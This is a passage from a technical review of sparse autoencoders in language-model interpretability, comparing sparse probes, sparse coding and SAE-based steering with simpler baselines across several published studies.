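The Californian scores give no reason to avoid using 702 columns. The denser models used more columns whose distributions differed between the states. This fits the theorem, although Aaronson and colleagues could not check its condition on the joint distribution. Census columns such as age and occupation mean the same thing in both states, but the meanings of SAE latents may be less stable.

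### Detecting harmful intent

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested sparse probes on detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They took harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, then made both harder to recognise. To the harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. For the harmless prompts, they placed alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words.

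The shifted test set came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from training, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test set 3,850. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

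An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same distribution, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

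The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe doesn't have to be sparse, so any drop in its score comes from information that the SAE lost or made harder to read. Using the reconstruction lowered the score by only 0.0018 on new prompts from the training distribution, but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on the shifted set. An SAE can evidently keep nearly everything a classifier needs for familiar prompts but lose part of what it needs for unfamiliar ones.

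Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sparse probes failed. Even with a perfect SAE, harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It may also have good latents for spurious cues, in which case sparsity would not stop a probe from using them. The reconstruction result supports the idea that the SAE missed something, but the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

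In one respect the comparison was unfair to SAEs, because the SAE exposed a flaw in the data and the linear probe benefited from the fix. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison.

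### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

One task could have been a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from recognising basketball players' names to spotting front-page headlines. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five methods that used Gemma-2-9B's raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network.

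Trying many methods and reporting the best test score will make any large family of methods look good. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its validation score before looking at its test score. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

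They then tried conditions that might favour sparse probes more. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. The result for small training sets is the most informative, because a sparse probe's advantage should be largest when examples are scarce. That advantage depends on the concept being a simple function of a few latents, which it probably wasn't for many of these tasks.

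Eight tasks tested the probes under distribution shift. In some, the test prompts were translated into another language. In others, the form of names was changed or historical figures were replaced with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations again did better than an SAE probe.

One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent with the description "mentions of living rooms". Used alone, this latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French. Its description was accurate for the English texts but too broad. The failure involved no spurious cue, and nobody reading the description would have had a reason to reject the latent.

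Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much spurious latents hurt a probe by asking a language model to rank its eight latents by relevance, then removing the least relevant. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while a third task appeared to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. They concluded that the losses came mainly from latents that did not carry over to the shifted data, and less from latents that were irrelevant from the start.

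They also examined an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic that SAE probes had a small advantage when they used each latent's highest activity anywhere in a prompt. This method raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent when the competitors read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the competitors could also combine information from the whole prompt, using a learned weighting of its tokens.

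### What a sparse probe can test

These results led the DeepMind team to give SAE research lower priority. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), objected to part of the reasoning. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general more than about SAEs.

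In the same exchange with Marks, DeepMind's side replied that the team had changed its mind because of many results together, including failures on other tasks, absorption and missing features. It added that SAEs should help with tasks people care about. In its view, a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a natural concept for the model or because the SAEs were poor.

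Marks is right about the sparse probes, and the theorem supports this, since it doesn't imply that a sparse rule will beat a dense one. The objection is weaker against the probe on reconstructed activations. That probe could use every latent and still lost accuracy on shifted prompts, which is direct evidence that the SAE didn't fully capture the activations.

Another response is to use SAEs for different tasks. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe that the negative results come from tasks such as detecting, steering towards or removing knowledge of a concept named in advance. For these tasks, people can write a prompt, or collect labels and train a probe. The positive results come from tasks where the aim is to find an unknown concept. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on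 it, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers. An SAE supplies a long list of candidate concepts for such questions without anyone having to specify them.

The question marks are a good example of a dataset flaw found with an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found another in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A latent that was active mainly on full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. However, they could find the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. SAEs may still be more convenient when a dataset has many flaws, because an SAE can list several cues separately, while a probe blends them into a single direction.

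An SAE also has to meet a lower standard when it is used for discovery. A list of candidates can be useful even if it is incomplete and partly wrong, because the researcher will check each one. The check has to include new data, because a property that predicts clicks on one website's headlines could fail on another's, just as the "living room" latent failed in French.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

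*Stop Probing, Start Coding* defends sparse codes in another way, by arguing that they are the right approach and that SAEs are a poor way to compute them. The argument is that, under superposition, a layer may store more concepts than a linear probe can read back. The paper gives the example of a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Leaving out constants, the number of dimensions needed to recover them is

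$$k\ln\frac{n}{k}=100\ln 10{,}000\approx920$$

for a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity, and

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln\frac{n}{k}\approx20{,}000$$

for a linear one that allows a small error. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions is large enough for the first method but far too small for the second. The paper's experiments suggest a constant of about 2 for the nonlinear method, which would raise 920 to about 1,840 and leave the comparison intact. The linear figure, however, is for a guarantee that covers every combination of 100 concepts. If the active concepts are chosen at random, the result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggests that a simple readout of 4,096 dimensions could identify roughly 300 of them. This may be why linear probes do so well in practice.

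A linear probe should fail on unusual combinations of concepts. The three arrows at 120 degrees from the earlier colour example are enough to show this. Suppose each input activates two of three concepts, with strengths between 0 and 1, and a probe must detect when the first concept is stronger than 0.5. The training data pair the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third.

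The three arrows add up to zero, so a linear probe's readings along them must too. A probe that reads 1 along the first arrow, 0 along the second and −1 along the third is perfect on the training data, because it returns the first concept's strength when the first two are active and zero or less when the last two are. On the missing pair, it returns the first strength minus the third. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, the reading is 0.3, which is below the detection threshold of 0.5, so the probe misses the concept. If both strengths are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, it misses three-quarters of the cases it should detect. Each of these inputs still determines the strengths of its concepts, because only one non-negative code with at most two active concepts fits it.

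An SAE is nonlinear, but its encoder is a fixed function fitted to the combinations seen in training. The alternative is to keep the dictionary fixed and minimise the usual sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty separately for each input. The paper does this with the FISTA algorithm, which starts from a code of zeros and alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and shrinking the latents towards zero. FISTA uses only the input and the dictionary, so none of its steps are fitted to the training combinations. If the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, sparse codes remain distinguishable even in new combinations.

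On synthetic data with combinations held out of training, codes from FISTA with the true dictionary gave about 97 per cent accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, which shows that the task is solvable. SAE codes did no better than the raw activations and often did worse. With a learned dictionary, FISTA still beat a linear probe when there were up to 500 concepts, scoring 92 per cent against 83 per cent in the paper's main comparison. With 10,000 concepts, the codes from the learned dictionary had an MCC of only about 0.3.

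To find the weak point, the researchers kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This brought modest gains at best. With 100 concepts, most SAEs had an MCC of 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for a dictionary learned with FISTA. TopK was an exception at this size, and its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions. But with 5,000 concepts, only 3 per cent of the latents that a TopK SAE activated were correct.

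A better encoder helped Nelson and colleagues on synthetic data, but their dictionaries already agreed closely between runs. A better encoder can do little when the dictionary's atoms point in the wrong directions.

More training data did not help the SAEs. With 100 concepts, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the MCC of the FISTA dictionary's codes from about 0.5 to 0.98. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

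The evidence from real language models is more limited. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, codes from a dictionary learned with FISTA gave an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent, compared with 95.6 for raw activations and 94.6 for a TopK SAE. The FISTA codes beat the SAE on every task but barely improved on a probe of the raw activations. These tests used familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language. The large advantage on new combinations has therefore been shown only on synthetic data.

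### Removing a gender cue from a profession classifier

So far, the probes' latents were selected automatically. Marks thinks a fairer test is to let people decide which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced a method for this called SHIFT ("spurious human-interpretable feature trimming") and tested it on biographies.

The biographies come from the Bias in Bios dataset. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the dataset's training portion as 257,478 short web biographies, each with one of 28 occupations and a gender inferred from pronouns. Several occupations are mostly men or mostly women. SHIFT starts from a subset in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier trained on it can fit the labels by detecting either profession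 or gender.

The method then has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations for these biographies.
2. Find the SAE latents with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's output.
3. Have a person read examples for each of these latents and mark those that concern gender.
4. Set the marked latents to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on what remains.

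Some of the influential latents responded to terms from medicine or academia, which are relevant to the task. Others detected the word "he" or female names. The researchers could not sort the model's neurons this way because they could not tell from a neuron's activity whether it concerned gender or profession.

The test set has equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that relied only on gender would predict profession correctly 50 per cent of the time and match gender 100 per cent of the time. An ideal classifier would score 100 per cent for profession and 50 per cent for gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT with a general-purpose SAE scored 88.5 per cent for profession and 54.0 per cent for gender, so the classifier had almost stopped relying on gender.

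*Decoding Dark Matter* also describes an automatic substitute for the human judge. It tries removing between 1 and 200 of the latents that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. This is convenient for comparing SAEs, but anyone with a balanced set could train a classifier on it directly. SHIFT is appealing because it doesn't need a balanced set. According to Marks, SHIFT is impressive because it removes the gender cue without any labelled data that separates gender from profession, not because it finds the cue, which is easy to guess.

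Researchers found that a much simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies, also worked well, and it requires neither an SAE nor access to the model's activations. This makes sense, since zeroing a latent that detects "he" has much the same effect as deleting the word. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and that SHIFT is therefore less certain to work on subtler cues, but maintains that the idea behind it is sound. A harder test would need a cue that no list of words can capture, such as a difference in how biographies describe the same achievement.

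Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because interpretability research takes a lot of effort that might instead produce data separating the two concepts. This seems right for gender and profession. It is less clear for another case Marks raises, in which a model's answers could reflect either what the model represents as true or what a human would believe. Collecting examples that separate these requires questions that humans get wrong but that are still labeled correctly.

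*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the biographies, comparing its own method of finding influential latents with SHIFT on three language models. It reports accuracy for the worst-performing group as well as the average, which matters because a classifier can do well on average and still fail on male nurses.

### Training against shortcuts

SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, turns SHIFT into a score called spurious correlation removal. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains that the test trains a classifier on data with a misleading correlation, zeroes the latents identified with the misleading cue, and measures accuracy on balanced data. A high score requires separate latents for the cue. When gender and profession are correlated, an SAE may mix them in one latent, and zeroing that latent to remove gender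 also removes information about profession that the classifier needs.

Two changes to training have raised this score, though not consistently. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) try to make latents rely less on which words usually occur together. They break up these combinations by replacing each token in the training text with "..." with a probability of 30 per cent before passing the text to the language model. They then train the SAE on the resulting activations with its usual objective.

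They applied this to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. The table gives their scores for spurious correlation removal, where higher is better.

| Model and training | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ordinary | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-160M, masked | 20.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 22.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, masked | 21.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 32.8 |

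Masking helped substantially in some settings and made little difference in others. It also reduced absorption at an L0 of 20 in both models, but slightly increased it in Gemma at L0s of 80 and 160. Without error bars, it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also repeated the eight distribution-shift tests from Kantamneni and colleagues at an L0 of 20. Masking improved the average AUC by 1.48 per cent for Pythia and 2.4 per cent for Gemma, but probes on the raw activations still performed better. One would expect modest gains, because hiding individual words weakens links between neighbouring words, but a link between two properties of a whole text, such as complaint and past tense, survives in the words that remain. Masking English text also does not train a latent to respond to the French term for a living room.

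Aligned training changes the SAE itself. For each latent, Brzozowski and Chung fix the inner product of the encoder direction $e_i$ and the atom $d_i$ at 1. They do this by training a free vector $a_i$ and computing the encoder direction from it:

$$e_i=a_i+\frac{1-a_i^{\top}d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i$$

In ordinary SAEs, many latents detect a direction that is nearly orthogonal to the one they add to the reconstruction. These latents tend to be harder to interpret and less likely to reappear in another run. The new constraint nearly eliminated latents that are never active and made dictionaries more similar across seeds.

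Aligned training had a mixed effect on spurious correlation removal. In SAEs with 65,000 latents, it did better than ordinary training at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was better above that. The constraint makes each latent's detector and atom match, but both can still represent a mixture of gender and profession.

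## Steering four labelled concepts in a language model

The biography experiments tracked only gender and profession, so they would have missed a side effect on any other property. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller et al.) looked for side effects using sentences generated with four known concepts. It compared how well SAE latents track the concepts with how well they control them. The latents tracked the concepts well, but steering one latent usually changed several concepts.

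### Sentences with known labels

The sentences came from a probabilistic grammar, a set of templates and word lists with a probability for each choice. It produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other), for eleven possible values in total. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" has the values active, present, positive and science.

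Mueller and colleagues could add a spurious correlation of any strength to the training data, though not to the test data, by including more sentences that were both scientific and positive. In a second series, they linked the past tense with the passive voice instead.

The study trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Two were the familiar ReLU and TopK designs, and a third, SpADE, makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the difference between two sentences' activations, which in theory makes the concepts that changed identifiable. The SSAEs were trained on the models' final layer and the others on a middle layer, so differences in their results may reflect the design, the layer or both. The ReLU SAEs were also hardly sparse, with about half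 of their latents active at a time, compared with under 3 per cent for TopK.

### Most latents track one concept

All the SAEs had high DCI scores for disentanglement and informativeness but low scores for completeness. Most latents therefore responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. To find out how many, Mueller and colleagues trained linear probes that could use only a limited number of latents. For most SAE designs, the probes stopped improving at about ten latents, but for the ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

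The correlation between science and positive sentiment had surprisingly little effect until it was strong. Supervised linear probes had the highest MCC, which stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and dropped sharply beyond 0.9. SpADE's MCC was lower but also steady up to 0.5. The SSAE's score barely changed even at a correlation of 1. Publicly available SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences.

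Based on these results, Mueller and colleagues expected steering a latent not to affect the other concepts. If steering failed, they thought it would be because one latent out of ten had too little effect on its own concept.

### Steering one latent at a time

For each of the eleven values, they took the latent whose activity correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back afterwards, so that only the edit changed the activations. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. (An increase of 1 in log-odds takes a probability from 50 to 73 per cent.)

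Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ after steering the latent for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ji}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity is low if steering a latent also changes other concepts. Independence is low if steering the latents for other concepts also changes this one.

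Neither score has an upper limit. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects together equal the intended effect, and at 0.29 they add up to more than three times as much. The sum covers seven to nine values, so at 0.29 the average side effect is between 38 and 49 per cent of the intended one. A shift from present to past tense counts twice, once for each value, which lowers the scores somewhat.

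The table gives the mean score for each SAE, with the best single case in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
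| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every mean selectivity score is below 1, and only two of the twelve best scores exceed 1. Even at 1.29, the side effects add up to 78 per cent of the intended effect. Mueller and colleagues are therefore generous in taking the best cases as a sign that each design can control at least one concept selectively.

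The correlation in the SAE's training data can't be the main cause of the side effects, because they were already large when the correlation was 0.1. Increasing the correlation to 0.9 made TopK latents less selective on Pythia but more selective on Gemma. Links between concepts that the language models learned from ordinary text may also have contributed to the side effects.

Another possible cause is the choice of latent, since the latent that best detects a concept may not be the one that controls it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the latents that had the largest estimated effect on the probe for the target concept. These latents had much larger effects but were slightly less selective. Both results make sense, because the new criterion selects for a large effect on the target without accounting for side effects.

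### Effects that add up but still overlap

Side effects might also occur because steering one latent changes the effect of steering another. To test this, Mueller and colleagues compared the effect of steering two latents together with the sum of their separate effects. The sums predicted the joint effects with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in the table. The researchers call two latents disjoint if their effects add up in this way.

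Latents can be disjoint without being selective. In a hypothetical model, two latents have perpendicular atoms, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and later layers turn an activation $(a,b)$ into a tense score of $a+0.5b$ and a sentiment score of $0.5a+b$.

| Edit | Change in tense | Change in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the first latent by 2 | +2 | +1 |
| Raise the second latent by 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Raise both by 2 | +3 | +3 |

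The effects add up exactly because everything after the edit is linear. But each latent changes both scores because the later layers use directions that differ from those of the atoms. Perpendicular atoms, which the iSAE's penalty encourages, therefore do not guarantee separate effects. Selective control depends on how the rest of the model uses each direction, which reconstruction does not measure.

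Additive effects are at least predictable. In the example, raising the first latent by 2 and lowering the second by 1 changes tense by 1.5 and does not change sentiment. Finding such a combination in a real model would require labels for every concept that must not change.

Additivity may also fail for behaviour that these probes don't measure. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three latents with nearly perpendicular atoms in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup with any one of them suppressed, but with all three suppressed at the same setting, it wrote sentences with placeholders instead of ingredients and steps.

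Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions after the joint edit, but in only 6 of 2,400 after random edits that distorted the activations equally. The joint edit was almost twice as strong as a single one, but that alone therefore doesn't explain the placeholder text. A probe for tense or sentiment could easily miss this kind of damage.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that testing four concepts on generated sentences is narrow. Both models are also small, and the scores come from probes rather than from text the models wrote. The study is good evidence that a well-disentangled code can work badly for steering, but it can't show how often this happens with the concepts people want to control.

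### Five hundred concepts and simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on a larger scale, with 500 concepts at each of four sites in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote 72 examples with each concept, and the benchmark paired these with 72 examples without it so that supervised methods could be compared with the SAEs.

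To test steering, they gave the model everyday instructions and had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For each concept, they used the steering strength that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

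The table shows averages over the four sites. Detection is measured by AUC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small added matrices. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and uses the result as the steering direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model.

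Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than any SAE latent, so the gap between detecting and controlling a concept is not unique to SAEs.

The SAEs did poorly even though the concepts came from their own labels, which should have favoured them. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which often describe particular words instead of the broader concept. Prompting is also a hard baseline to beat, since these models were trained to follow instructions.

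### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that poor results come largely from choosing the wrong latents to steer. They take the tokens that a latent's atom promotes most when read directly as a next-token prediction. A latent has a high input score if it is active on those tokens in the text the model reads, and a high output score if steering it makes the model produce them. Steering worked much better with high-output-score latents, while latents with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant.

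Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used AxBench's scoring to measure the gain from this kind of selection on three models. They also tried their own criterion, which picks the latents that most change how concentrated the model's next-token prediction is.

| Latents steered | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
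| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in prediction | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Using the output score raised the results by 71 to 80 per cent, which supports Arad and colleagues. Adding the second criterion raised them by a further 41, 37 and 13 per cent on the three models, all below the paper's headline figure of 52.5 per cent. The paper's results may be slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. Even so, the best score in the table is less than half of what prompting achieved in AxBench.

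Better labels may help more. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags that users had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For instance, a latent received the tag "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. From each forum, they kept up to 50 of the best matches that passed a minimum output score, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately.

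On Gemma-2-9B, latents labelled from several of the forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 on this model, but prompting was still better. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the labels and how the latents were matched to them. SAEs with high and low L0 did about equally well.

This is a partial answer to AxBench, as Jørgensen and Hansen say. AxBench fixed its 500 concepts before testing any method, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that matched a latent well. Their result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, which is less useful to someone who needs to control one particular concept. They also describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking whether a label is right.

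Steering a single latent may not be enough when ten or more share a concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank latents by how differently they respond to examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then steer the top hundred or more together. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, some of the new sets steered better than the original.

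Adding latents whose atoms were similar to those of the top-ranked latents raised success rates over using the ranking alone in all 24 comparisons, though usually by less than two percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent.

Combining latents could also work better than a simple steering vector. On sentiment in Llama-2-7B, the best of the original SAE methods succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.0 per cent for a vector computed from the difference in mean activations. The evaluation measured only success and fluency, so it does not show whether steering with a hundred latents also changed other concepts.

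### Interpretable latents and useful latents

People usually choose a latent to steer by reading its description, which assumes that interpretable latents steer better. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on 90 SAEs covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by average interpretability and by average steering score, then compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They found a $\tau$ of 0.298, which means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time.

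The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 320 or more, it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Wang and colleagues then compared interpretability with the percentage gain in steering from selecting latents by their effect on predictions, and found a $\tau$ of −0.07. They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because it uses the average interpretability of the whole SAE rather than that of the selected latents, and because an SAE that steered badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain.

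Scores for individual latents are more direct evidence. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored all 65,536 latents of an SAE for the image model CLIP. The interpretability score measured how well a latent's activity matched a named visual concept. To score steerability, they showed a blank white image to a model that describes pictures, held one latent at a fixed value, and compared the model's one-word answer with the latent's label.

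| | Above-average steerability | Below-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average interpretability | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Below-average interpretability | 25.0% | 36.3% |

In this SAE, 18.8 per cent of latents were above average in both interpretability and steerability, only slightly more than the 17.0 per cent expected if the two properties were unrelated. An interpretable latent had a 49 per cent chance of being steerable, compared with 44 per cent for latents in general. Using the average as the cut-off is arbitrary, but a good description was a poor guide to whether a latent could be used for control.

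The SAE also lacked latents for many concepts. It covered 96 per cent of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 73 and 55 per cent of two longer lists based on ImageNet, the image collection it was trained on.

### One latent with different effects in different contexts

Even a latent with a strong effect may not have the same effect in every context. Its atom is fixed, but later layers process its contribution together with the rest of the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one latent from Gemma-2-2B's activations in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a latent worked like a reusable steering vector, these changes would point in the same direction every time.

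They first looked at latents that help the model recall which country a city is in, where one might expect a stable effect. Among the latents with enough data, only 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka SAE had a single consistent direction. Larger shares (14, 36 and 30 per cent, respectively) had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns.

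This is consistent with the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found, because two latents' effects can add up within each prompt and still differ from one prompt to the next. The test is strict. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a latent that always made "France" more likely could still fail if its effects on other words varied. Removing a latent at its normal activity is also a gentler edit than setting it to five times its maximum.

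The effect of steering can also change with its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on statements such as a chatbot's reminder that it is an AI. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Raising the latent did not produce more disclaimers, and at the highest setting they disappeared. At a moderate setting, the model began to answer like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering Gemma-2-2B caused a similar switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we", but the text stayed coherent.

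Hoang and colleagues found even less consistency in latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule stated there. Of 239 cases, only three had a single consistent direction and three more had a simple structure. Yet these latents strongly affected performance. In one task, the model had to find a trigger word in a list and give the label the prompt had assigned to it. Removing nine TopK latents together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The right answer in such tasks depends on the prompt, so a latent can be essential to the operation without favouring any particular word.

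## Extra information that makes factors recoverable

In many of the failures described so far, a code that mixed the factors fitted the data at least as well as the true code. One remedy is to give the training method information beyond the individual inputs, such as the time of each recording, a second image of the same scene, or the result of an experiment. Another is to assume more about how the factors act. Several proofs show which mixed codes each kind of extra information rules out.

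In the earlier example of an object's size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, the extra information must rule out the code rotated by 45 degrees, $w_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $w_2=(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$.

Most of the assumptions below involve a different kind of sparsity from the one an SAE's penalty encourages. They allow every factor to be active on every input, but require that only a few factors change between two examples, that each factor affects only a few outputs, or that only a few factors matter for a task.

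### Time or class

The first identifiability proof for VAEs came from Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) receives a second variable $u$ with each input, such as a class label, a time or the previous observation. It assumes that the factors are independent among inputs with the same $u$:
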